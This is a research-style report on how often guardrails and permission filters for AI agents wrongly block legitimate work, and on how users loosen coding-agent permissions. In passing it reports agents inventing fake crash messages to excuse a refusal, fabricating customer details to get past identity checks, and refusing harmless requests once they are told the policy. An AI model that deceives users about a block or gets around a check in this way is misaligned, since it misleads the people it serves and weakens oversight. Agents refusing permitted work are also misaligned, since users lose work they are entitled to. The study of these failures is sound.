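The log has to include the user's request and the steps before the call, because a labeller can't tell from `rm -rf ./build` alone whether the user asked for it or the agent guessed badly. Mixing calls the filter stopped with calls it allowed also helps, so that the labeller doesn't know which are which.

Labels should describe what the agent did, not what the tester expected it to do. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) ran five AI models through 120 office tasks, half of which were designed to end in a breach of company policy. People then read all 600 transcripts and changed 32 of the original labels. In 14 cases the agent had avoided the breach, and in 18 it had committed one during a task meant to be harmless. Under the original labels, correctly blocking one of those 18 breaches would have counted as a false block.

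Two people who label the same calls will agree often by chance, especially if nearly all calls are legitimate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the share of cases on which they agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, had reviewers check 100 test episodes for a benchmark of policy filters without seeing the existing labels. The reviewers agreed with those labels on 98% of the episodes, for a kappa of 0.96. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, got 88% agreement (44 of 50 actions) and a kappa of 0.82. The difference probably comes more from the cases than from the labellers, since Shang and colleagues discarded cases without a definite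 answer, while Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous. Discarding doubtful cases makes labels cleaner, but it may remove the tool calls on which a filter is most likely to go wrong.

Disagreement between labellers affects some results much more than others. If a second labeller in the audit judged 20 of the 308 false blocks to be dangerous calls, the false block rate would fall only from 0.77% to 0.72%, but precision would rise from under 4% to 10%, and false blocks per catch would fall from 26 to nine. An operator who relies on the break-even rule should therefore calculate it with both sets of labels.

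### Trying a filter on live traffic

Log-only mode tests a filter as a replay does, but on live calls. In Prempti, the command `premptictl mode monitor` turns it on, and `premptictl logs -f` shows the verdicts as they arrive. Prempti enforces its rules by default, so an operator has to choose monitor mode before starting.

When the filter runs on live traffic instead of replayed logs, it can check the state of the system. A stored command line is enough to test a keyword rule, but a structured check also needs information such as the directory the agent was working in or whether a Git rebase was under way, which ordinary logs may not record. Live traffic also includes tools and projects people have started using since the last log.

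Replaying the few sessions that CNCF recommends is enough to find a rule that fires constantly, such as one for `| sh` that also matches `| sha256sum`, but not to show that false blocks are rare. If five sessions of 50 calls produced no false matches, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

In log-only mode the filter doesn't block any calls during the trial, so this mode suits an operator who has other safeguards or was already running without a filter. When a rule's verdict is "ask", the log also can't show whether the user would have approved the call, so somebody has to judge that.

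### AgentTrust on two sets of actions

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a rule-based filter. The system checks shell commands, database queries, cloud operations and other tool calls. Its second version, from June 2026, combines 170 rules with an AI reviewer, but Yang also tested the rules alone. Each action gets one of four verdicts: "allow" (it runs), "warn" (it runs with a caution), "review" (it waits for a person to decide) or "block" (it is refused). Yang counts any verdict except "allow" on a harmless action as an error.

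The first of the two main test sets has 630 actions, of which 188 are harmless. It covers the same kinds of threat as the rules, and Yang scored it with a patched version of the rules. The rules wrongly flagged 4 of the harmless actions (2.1%). The second set has 189 realistic actions that Yang assembled independently of the rules. The rules wrongly flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions in this set. Yang's published percentages are consistent only with a total of 58 harmless actions, so the rules must have flagged 13 of them.

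Both samples are small. The 95% intervals are roughly 1% to 5% for the first set and 14% to 35% for the second. They don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true rate for actions like those in the second set could be one in seven or one in three.

The 22.4% figure also doesn't show how much harmless work the rules stopped, because it includes warnings, and an action with a warning still runs. prodnull reports blocks and warnings separately in a test of pattern rules combined with a trained classifier. Of 234 harmless samples, the system blocked 3.8% and gave warnings on 18.4%. The total of 22.2% is almost the same as Yang's figure, but fewer than a fifth of these errors were blocks.

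Yang expected the objection that the rules did badly on the second set because there weren't enough of them. To test this, Yang wrote more rules for cloud services, automated builds and Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Yang wrote them using development examples and then tested them on actions held back for the purpose. The share of actions that got exactly the right verdict rose from 48% to 56%:

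| Kind of action | Original rules | With added rules | AI reviewer (Claude Opus 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that install something lasting | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| File and configuration changes | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Sending data over the network | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Automated builds and infrastructure | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Installing packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
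| Monitoring, including harmless look-alikes | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All | 48% | 56% | 85% |

The last three categories didn't improve at all. Yang argues that they depend on intent, which no rule can detect from the text. For example, an engineer debugging a program and a thief looking for passwords can both type `kubectl get secret`.

The example is sound, but the results don't fit the argument as neatly. Yang's table also classifies network traffic and automated builds as intent-dependent, yet adding rules raised those categories by 13 and 12 points. The eight categories average about 24 actions each, so a single action changes a category's result by around four points.

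The added rules cut the miss rate for dangerous actions from 52.9% to 33.3% but left the rate of false flags at 22.4%, which matters more for helpfulness. A new rule can flag more actions, but it can't clear one that an old rule already flags. Clearing the 13 harmless actions would require narrowing the rules that flagged them, as in the audit. Yang's experiment only added rules, so it doesn't show how far narrowing could have lowered the false-flag rate.

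Yang, an independent researcher, wrote the rules and built the system and the tests alone. Someone who was not an author relabelled the 189 actions without seeing the original labels, and agreement between the new and original labels was 0.82 (kappa). Both sets are curated, and the second pairs attacks with harmless actions that look like them. Yang says the absolute figures may not carry over to real traffic.

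### Keywords in outgoing email

Wu and Gong provide a second measurement of a simple text filter, this time on office work. The agents in their test could read company files, send email and share documents. Wu and Gong replayed the finished transcripts through a filter that looked for dollar amounts, percentages below 25%, and words such as "salary", "headcount", "pricing", "discount", "incident" and "breach".

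Across the five models, the filter blocked 5 of the 296 harmless transcripts (1.7%) and 122 of the 304 that broke a policy (40%). Most breaches depended on facts that didn't appear in the text, such as whether a recipient had left the company. Wu and Gong counted only outright blocks as errors, so their 1.7% and Yang's 22.4% would measure different things even if the tasks were the same.

The 1.7% is also less certain than it looks. Each of the five models had exactly one false block, and all five did the same tasks. If the same task caused all five blocks, the evidence is closer to one false block in 60 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

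Precision was 96%, but only because half of the transcripts contained a breach. With one breach in 1,000 transcripts, precision would be about 2%. Wu and Gong built the filter as a simple baseline and say it doesn't represent commercial products. A payroll or sales team would probably see many more false blocks, since they use words like "salary" and "pricing" every day.

### Auto mode at 0.4% and 19.8%

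The model-based reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, it reviews the call again in a second stage, reasoning before it decides.

Anthropic ran both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of legitimate calls. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, or from roughly 850 false blocks to 40 if nearly all the calls were legitimate. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

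Anthropic doesn't explain how it labelled the 10,000 calls. The figure also comes from an early version of the reviewer. Before auto mode became the default in August 2026, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, including a project's Git status when a command could discard unsaved work. It published new miss rates but no new false block rate. It says about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company and customer, included a denial, but that figure doesn't separate false blocks from correct ones.

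Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, got a very different result. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. The researchers knew which items each request covered, so an AI model could check every action against a fixed answer. A person verified a sample of 50.

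The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 111 of these were safe. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111, or 19.8%. But 42 of the safe actions were edits to files inside a project, which auto mode allows without review. The reviewer blocked 31.9% of the 69 safe actions it judged. The six labels on which the person and the AI model disagreed all concerned file edits, so such disagreements affect the 19.8% more than the 31.9%.

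Neither result disproves the other, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. A filter's false block rate is an average over different kinds of legitimate action, weighted by how common each kind is. If 2% of legitimate calls in ordinary work were as ambiguous as those in the stress test, and the reviewer made no mistakes on the other 98%, its overall false block rate would be 0.4%.

The stress test contains an example of this weighting. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of safe actions on low-impact systems, such as a development queue, and 34.8% on high-impact ones, such as a production queue. About 41% of the safe actions were on high-impact systems. If only 5% had been, the same reviewer would have blocked about 10.5% of safe actions overall instead of 19.8%.

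The rate also depends on which calls are counted. Ji and colleagues left out read-only actions, most of which auto mode allows automatically. If they had included them and the agents had made three harmless reads for every safe change, the 19.8% would have been about 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include those that auto mode allows before the reviewer sees them.

A likely cause of AgentTrust's gap is that its rules had been adjusted to actions like those in the first set. When developers fix the false blocks they see, a test on similar actions underestimates how often the rules will block other harmless actions. The second set wasn't harder for every filter. The AI model GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 19.7% of harmless actions in the first set and only 6.9% in the second, while the rules did worse on the second. prodnull's filter also had trouble with unfamiliar material. In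 a sample from another source, it caught every attack but wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless items. prodnull attributes this to harmless material varying more from one setting to another than attacks do.

Operators can get a more useful estimate by measuring the rate separately for each kind of action and weighting the results by their own logged traffic, because even the most realistic published figure can't correct for all this.

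### What happens after the first block

If the logged agents ran without a filter, a replay is accurate up to the first block in each session. Until then, the filter would have allowed every call, so the agent would have done what the log shows. The log can't show what would have happened after that, because the later calls would have depended on how the agent responded to the block.

In the audit, the count of 60 sessions with a false block (7.5% of all sessions) is therefore more reliable than the count of 308 false blocks. With the filter running live, an agent whose log shows ten matches might have been blocked once and easily found another way, or its session might have ended at the first block.

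Fixed calls do help an operator compare filters. Shang and colleagues tested several filters on the same proposed calls, so the comparison was fair, but no agent could respond to a block.

Agents change their behaviour when they know the rules. When Shang and colleagues included the policy in the agent's instructions, the share of risky episodes in which it broke the policy fell from over 98% to about 15%. The agent also refused about 9% of harmless requests, up from none. So if an operator tells an agent which commands a filter blocks, its calls will probably differ from those logged before it was told.

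Replaying a filter over logs from agents that already ran behind it can make the filter seem less disruptive than it is. The agents may have learned from earlier refusals to avoid certain commands, and the logs may omit commands that the filter blocked.

Wu and Gong compared after-the-fact checks with simulated live ones for a more elaborate filter, which consults a database of the company's staff and documents. The decisions were identical on all 2,975 calls, as expected from a deterministic filter. But this doesn't show that an agent would have made the same later calls after a real block.

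Ji and colleagues ran their agents live, so their results include the agents' reactions to blocks. In the service-restart tasks, the agents often responded to a block by retrying the commands one at a time, and each refusal counted as another false block. Those tasks account for 13 of the 22 false blocks, so the 19.8% partly reflects how persistent the agents were. Replaying only the first attempts would have produced fewer false blocks.

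*Shall We Approve?* (2026) also compares approval systems for coding agents on live runs. When a system blocks a command, the test software undoes the command's effects and gives the agent the reason. The agent then continues, up to a total of 60 steps, so the record includes what it did after the block.

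## Running the same tasks with and without a guardrail

Researchers run live agents on the same tasks with and without the guardrail to see how the agents react to a block, which a replay can't show. They keep the model, tools, instructions and starting data the same, so any difference in the results should come from the guardrail or from chance.

The researchers then compare the share of tasks completed, the number of forbidden actions, the number of retries, and the tokens or time used. A guardrail can increase the share of tasks completed by stopping mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong flight, that would have made a task fail. But false blocks can also make tasks fail that would have succeeded. A change in the share shows only the net effect, so the share can rise even if false blocks cause some failures.

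### What 50 tasks can show

*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She et al., April 2026) compares agents with and without fixed checks on their tool calls. In one comparison, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 18 of 50 airline customer-service tasks without the checks and 24 with them.

Agents' behavior varies between runs, so some tasks would have come out differently on a second run even if nothing had changed. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the tasks whose outcomes differed between the two runs. If the guardrail makes no difference, each of these tasks is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real tasks did. Here it was 0.18, the value the test gives for 10 tasks gained and 4 lost. Researchers usually call a result significant only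 if p is below 0.05.

Suppose that 24% of tasks have different outcomes in the two runs. With 50 tasks, 12 would differ, and they would have to split at least 10 to 2 for a significant result, which is a change of 16 percentage points in the success rate. With 300 tasks, 72 would differ, and a split of 45 to 27 would be enough, a change of 6 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true change would have to be about 20 points with 50 tasks and 8 points with 300.

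Many guardrails probably have a smaller effect than that. If a guardrail falsely blocks 0.4% of calls, up to 18% of 50-call tasks will include at least one false block. If a tenth of those tasks fail as a result, the success rate falls by about 2 percentage points, and an experiment would need about 4,700 tasks to detect the drop reliably. Hong and colleagues put the cost of one benchmark run of 50 to 300 tasks at about $80. At that price, running 4,700 tasks with and without the guardrail would cost between about $2,500 and $15,000.

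The assumed 24% is realistic. *LEANGUARD* compares two versions of a guard that differed only in how much a refusal explained. With the paper's largest model, the two versions had different outcomes on 73 of 278 tasks (26%). In 51 of those tasks, neither version refused any calls, so refusals can't have caused the difference.

Evaluators can reduce this noise by running each task several times or by removing the randomness. The same researchers removed it in a second experiment by starting both runs from the same saved state and having the model always choose its most likely next word. The agents solved 1,918 harmless cases only without the guard, and the guard had intervened in all but 13 of them.

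### How a guardrail can raise the success rate

Hong and colleagues tested structured checks, which they call symbolic guardrails. For example, before an agent cancels a ticket, the software checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. The agents received the full policy in their instructions both with and without the guardrails, so only the enforcement was meant to differ.

They used three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. τ²-Bench covers airline customer service, CAR-bench covers an in-car voice assistant, and MedAgentBench covers electronic medical records.

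| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, unguarded | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, same set of tools | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, general web requests | 300 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

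Success rose in all five comparisons, but only two of the gains were significant. Hong and colleagues say their tests may detect only large effects. The GPT-5 airline result, 34 tasks against 35, is compatible with a true loss of around 10 points.

Some guarded tools also required extra information, such as the customer's ID in addition to the ticket number. Having to supply it may have made the agent more careful, apart from any effect of the guardrail itself. This can't explain the gain on CAR-bench, which was the largest of all, because the tools there needed no such changes.

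Hong and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest that the refusals themselves helped. The agent learned from a refusal which requirement it had broken, and could then try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, looked more closely at where such gains come from. They also used τ²-Bench's airline tasks, but with a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that cancels a non-refundable booking fails the task without seeing an error. If a guardrail blocks the cancellation, the agent has another chance to complete the task correctly.

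Reddy and colleagues added four checks, which they call gates, and ran each of the 50 tasks five times with them and five times without. The success rate rose from 29.6% without the gates to 42.0% with them, and a clustered bootstrap over tasks gave a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21 points for the gain. A second experiment with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

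Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success rose by 19 points on those tasks and by 5 points on the other 24, and the smaller change could be due to chance. This comparison is worth making in any such experiment, because if success changes just as much on tasks where the guardrail never acted, the guardrail is probably not the cause.

The gates also made many mistakes. Reddy and colleagues checked each refusal against the benchmark's answer key and counted it as a false block if the correct solution included the refused action:

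| Gate | Refusals | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 40 | 5% |
| Does the change follow the basic-economy rules? | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The main experiment did not include the basic-economy gate, which was a fifth candidate. About a fifth of all refusals were false blocks, and the baggage gate caused 40 of these 63 false blocks. The overall success rate does not show this, so an operator who looked only at the 12-point gain would keep a rule that is wrong 95% of the time.

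Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but their evidence is mixed. Removing that gate from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Even removing the passenger gate, which made no mistakes, seemed to help, so a lot of this variation is probably noise.

### How a guardrail can lower it

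*LEANGUARD* tested a much broader policy, with 45 rules written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, attempted 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench. They completed 72.7% of the tasks without a guard. When the guard returned only a notice that the call had not run, success fell to 68.9% (p = 0.007). When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded rate (p = 0.21).

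The 2-point difference between the bare and the explained refusals could also be chance (p = 0.13). But explanations changed what the agents did after a refusal. The agents made 719 blocked calls with explanations and 983 without. They also recovered from refusals more often, meaning that they met the missing requirement and then carried out the refused action. They did this for 48 of 526 refused actions (9.1%) with explanations and 34 of 620 (5.5%) without.

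These recovery rates are misleadingly low. Of the 1,613 policy refusals in the two guarded conditions, 191 concerned something the agent had already done and 153 concerned something the policy never allows, so there was nothing to recover in those cases. Another 534 were attempts to use a tool that wasn't the agent's, mostly by telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own device.

A second experiment shows what happens when a policy is too narrow for the work. It used DTap, a collection of attacks and harmless tasks for agents. The guard let agents read the customer's own records and public data, but gave no permission to change anything. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%:

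| Type of work | Unguarded | Read-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0% |
| Operating system files | 22.2% | 3.0% |

The harmless telecom tasks rarely involve changing a record, so the policy didn't reduce success there. A travel agent, however, can't do its job without making bookings. About half of the lost tasks (992 of 1,918) failed because the policy blocked one step, registering the patient in the medical tasks. Excluding the medical tasks, success still falls from 60.2% to 24.3%.

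The guard enforced its policy correctly in most of these cases. But from the customer's point of view, asking a travel agent for a flight is a legitimate request, and it went unfulfilled.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what their tools already check. In the retail part of τ²-Bench, the tools refuse many forbidden requests, so fewer mistakes get through for a guardrail to catch, but it can still block allowed requests. Reddy and colleagues tested a set of gates on eight retail tasks, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That difference may be due to chance, although they traced most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries.

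*LEANGUARD* shows the same pattern on far more tasks. When refusals came with explanations, success rose by 2.4 points in airline tasks and 2.5 in telecom, but fell by 7.9 in retail. One of its retail rules was also stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Since 164 calls broke only that rule or a similar one in telecom, at least some were probably false blocks. All three studies point in the same direction on airline tasks, and their main disagreement comes from adding a broad policy where the tools were already strict.

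The scope of the policy also matters. Reddy and colleagues enforced four rules that they could check against the database. A policy with 45 rules has more chances to be wrong, and the read-only policy refused whole categories of work. On the same *LEANGUARD* tasks, the success rate was 71.6% with ToolSafe and 66.9% with Progent, two guards from other groups.

In the two studies that reported gains, every refusal came with a reason for the agent. Reddy and colleagues note that part of their gain may come from this explanation rather than from the block itself. They didn't test refusals without a reason, so they can't separate the two effects.

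It is less clear how much the model's strength matters. A weaker model makes more mistakes for a guardrail to catch, but it may also be worse at finding another way to do the task when the guardrail blocks an action. In Hong and colleagues' airline tasks, GPT-4o gained 12 points and the stronger GPT-5 gained 2. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, even GPT-5.2 gained 10.4 points, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval starts just above zero and they didn't repeat the experiment. GPT-5.2 is the strongest model in these studies, and it is no longer among the leading ones.

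Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) give the most pessimistic account in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 165 airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, three times each, with two small models. Their guardrail was a reviewer that used the same model as the agent. It judged each proposed action and could ask for up to three attempts. When the reviewer's instructions included the policy, the success rate changed by −3.4 to +0.6 points. Token use was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high.

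Checking accounts for only part of that increase. The guarded agents also had a separate planning step that the unguarded agents lacked, and no condition had planning without review. A fixed check in ordinary software would cause almost no increase apart from the agent's own retries.

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents seldom recover after a block. They define recovery as completing the task after at least one intervention, and report rates from nearly zero to 21%. But these agents usually failed even without a block. They completed 21.3% of tasks in episodes without any rejection or tool error, and 18.7% in episodes with only rejections. The results are stronger evidence that the agents were weak than that the blocks harmed them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody has independently replicated Sah and colleagues' finding and rates its certainty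 as very low.

Differences in scoring also explain part of the disagreement. Sah and colleagues' main measure counts a task as a safe success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Safe success was below 5% in most conditions. In many cases, the agent had made up a customer's details to get past the identity check. Hong and colleagues count a task as a success if it meets the benchmark's own criteria, and they report violations separately. Operators need both measures to judge how much a guardrail reduces helpfulness, since an agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have done work that nobody wanted.

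The choice of tasks can change the result as much as any of this. When Reddy and colleagues used eight tasks they selected because agents often break the policy in them, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.

### What agents do after a block

Many agents repeat a call after a guardrail refuses it. In *LEANGUARD*, 30% of refusals without an explanation led to the same call and another refusal, compared with 22% of refusals with one. The smallest model repeated calls just as often either way. Reddy and colleagues describe a task in which the same gate kept blocking GPT-4o mini, which failed all five times.

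Sah and colleagues found that long loops of rejections were rare with their reviewer. More than 95% of rejection streaks were a single rejection, and only 28 reached the limit of three. In those 28, the reviewer gave the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

Other agents complete the task in a permitted way after a rejection. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. When the reviewer rejected this, the agent apologised, asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and then completed the change. The reviewer was right to intervene, and doing so added one question to the conversation.

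Some agents give up on the blocked action but finish the rest of the task, so it would be wrong to count every blocked task as a failure. In *LEANGUARD*, agents completed about 35% of the tasks in which they never recovered from a refusal, compared with about three-quarters of those in which they did. This gap overstates the effect of recovering, because agents are more likely to recover on easy tasks.

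An agent may also invent an excuse. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a banking agent built on GPT-4o that refused to reveal payment details until the customer had entered a one-time password. When a tester threatened to end the connection, the agent produced three detailed error messages for a crash that had not happened. Once the tester offered the password, the agent carried on as normal.

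The J.P. Morgan researchers then tried to reproduce this under controlled conditions. They blocked the customer's request with a fixed rule and had a second AI model play an increasingly frustrated customer. They gradually removed the agent's other options, such as admitting it was an AI or citing a policy. During the first 360 turns, the rule blocked 89 actions and the agent invented nothing. They also ran eight longer sessions, of 60 turns each, with most or all of the honest options removed. In six of these, the agent invented technical problems in between 1 and 30 turns. In another session, the agent blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a billing module, although its instructions mentioned no such module.

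Rodríguez and colleagues provide weak evidence about ordinary guardrails because they tested one model, designed the rules to conflict, and had told the agent in earlier steps that plausible explanations were acceptable. Their results suggest that agents rarely invent excuses when they can still honestly say they can't help. An operator can leave that option open by letting the agent report that a filter stopped it.

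If an agent invents an excuse for a false block, such as a server timeout, the user won't report the block and it won't show up in a user survey. So an experiment should count blocks from the guardrail's log and compare them with what the agent told the user.

### No controlled test of a keyword list

Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues and *LEANGUARD* all tested structured checks, and Sah and colleagues tested a model-based reviewer. No published experiment seems to have run agents on the same tasks with and without a pure keyword list, so the results above may not hold for keyword lists.

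The airline policy in τ²-Bench forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. No fixed check can enforce this rule as written, because somebody has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead use a weaker but more precise rule, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer mentions the word "compensation".

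A customer who writes "I spent the night at the airport and want a voucher" or "please compensate me" has asked for compensation without using the word, and would get nothing. Customers who misspell the word or write in another language would also get nothing. The agent can't easily help them, because prompting a customer to say "compensation" comes close to the unrequested offer that the policy forbids.

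In a later version of the paper, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), the customer's response has to match the word exactly. Read literally, that rule would also stop someone who writes "I'd like compensation for the delay". Hong and colleagues present the example as an engineering trade-off. They ran only rules they had judged enforceable as written, so their success rates don't include this one.

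*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research team that used rules on command text in its everyday work to keep a coding agent away from part of its code. Over seven weeks the rules refused 64 commands. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands on one line, and the filter refused the whole line because just one of them contained a guarded term. The team didn't work without the rules for comparison, so the count doesn't show how much time the refusals added.

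The closest controlled test is in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), where keyword matching determined which tools an agent could see. Agents completed 61% of tasks when they saw the five best-matching tools at each step and 72% when they saw ten, both lower than with all tools visible. Hiding a tool differs from refusing a call, though, because an agent that gets a refusal at least learns that something blocked the call.

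A proper test would need at least three conditions: no guardrail, the keyword list, and a structured check meant to prevent the same harms. The refusal messages should be equally informative in both guarded conditions. In the no-guardrail condition, the keyword list should still run in log-only mode to show which tasks it would have interrupted. Researchers should also finalize the list before they see the tasks. Reddy and colleagues name this as a weakness of their study, since they repeated it with new runs but never with new tasks.

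Most of the tasks should come from ordinary logged work, but the researchers should also add harmless tasks that contain the listed words. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct these by pairing each attack on a retail agent with at least one related request that the policy allows. In one pair, the attacker wants a refund put on a new gift card sent to an outside email address, while the honest customer wants the refund put on a gift card already in the account. A filter that looks for "refund" and "gift card" would treat both requests the same way. The researchers should report the added tasks separately, because mixing them with the ordinary ones would make false blocks look far more common than they are.

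The experiment could use far fewer than 4,700 tasks. If false blocks affect 18% of tasks and a tenth of those fail, the loss is about 2 percentage points across all tasks but 10 among the affected ones. Researchers could first apply the list to about 1,000 logged tasks to find the 190 or so in which it would block something legitimate. They could then run only those tasks, with and without the list, and multiply the loss by 18% to estimate the loss across all tasks. Under the same assumption about chance differences, this smaller experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the loss. However, the researchers must be able to restore each project or database to its state at the start of the task, and some of the 190 tasks won't trigger the list again because the agent may choose different commands the second time.

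## How users of coding agents loosen their permission controls

In the experiments above, the researchers controlled the guardrail and kept it on throughout. In everyday use, people can add exceptions, approve requests without reading them, or switch the filter off, so a filter with too many false blocks can lose its protective value as well as interrupt work. The makers of coding agents have published some figures on how often people loosen controls, but nearly all of these figures concern approval requests rather than keyword blocks.

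In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs most shell commands. Users can save rules in a settings file that tell it to run a command without asking, always ask first, or refuse to run it. The rules match the text of the command, so the saved permissions work as a keyword allowlist. For example, `Bash(npm run build)` allows one exact command, and `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that starts with `python`.

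Claude Code's manual mode interrupts the user whenever a command isn't on the allowlist. This happens far more often than a match with a denylist, and mostly with harmless commands. People probably loosen such a system sooner than they would a short denylist, so the figures below may overstate how many would disable a keyword guardrail.

### What Claude Code users approve and allow

Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default:

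| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved | 61% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who had at some point bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts off | 25% |

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. But if nearly all the proposed commands are harmless, a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the requests it checks. Anthropic also contrasts the 97% with how users respond to plans, which outline the agent's work before it starts. Users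 may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, however, so their rejections are weak evidence of how closely they read safety prompts.

The saved rules are stronger evidence of loosening. Of the 49.5%, 5 percentage points are users who allow any shell command, and another 43 are users who allow any program in a language such as Python or JavaScript. Such a program can delete files or send data over the network, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Very few users with shell rules kept them all narrow.

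Anthropic adds that the share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in the file until someone removes it, so the share tends to rise as people use the software for longer, even if they aren't becoming less careful.

The 62% is a loose measure because a single click on "don't ask again" is enough to count. The 25% measures how people start their sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Turning off prompts in a container puts much less at risk than doing so on a laptop full of personal documents.

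Trębacz and colleagues describe similar habits among Codex users. Some switch to Full Access mode, in which the software enforces no limits, some write overly broad rules, and some approve commands they don't understand. Even in OpenAI's internal traffic, "a sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Trębacz and colleagues don't give an exact share.

### Settings files on GitHub

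The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counted how many allowed a program to run with any arguments and without a prompt:

| Program | Ordinary use | Files that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Searching for files | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Deleting files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Transferring data over the network | 21.3% |
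| `git push` | Uploading code changes | 19.7% |
| `python` | Running Python programs | 14.5% |
| `node` | Running JavaScript programs | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Running shell commands | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files, or about 200, contained any deny rule.

These files may overstate how common broad permissions are, because they aren't a random sample of users. Each file holds one person's settings for one project, and UpGuard notes that programmers normally keep such files out of shared code, so people who publish them may be less experienced or less careful than average. Users who have never saved a permission may also have no such file.

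Other features of the sample would make broad rules look less common. A user may have several projects and a broad rule in only one, and the files leave out rules saved for all of a user's projects at once. This may partly explain why 14.5% of UpGuard's files allow any Python program, while 43% of Anthropic's users had a rule for Python or a similar language. UpGuard also published its study five months before Anthropic's June count.

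Some of these broad permissions may be accidental. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, and UpGuard found that the suggested rule can cover a command with any arguments. Someone who has approved several downloads from one site might then allow downloads from any site. The `find` command can run other programs as well as search for files, and many of the users who allowed it probably didn't know that.

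### One dangerous command among many prompts

To test how closely people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

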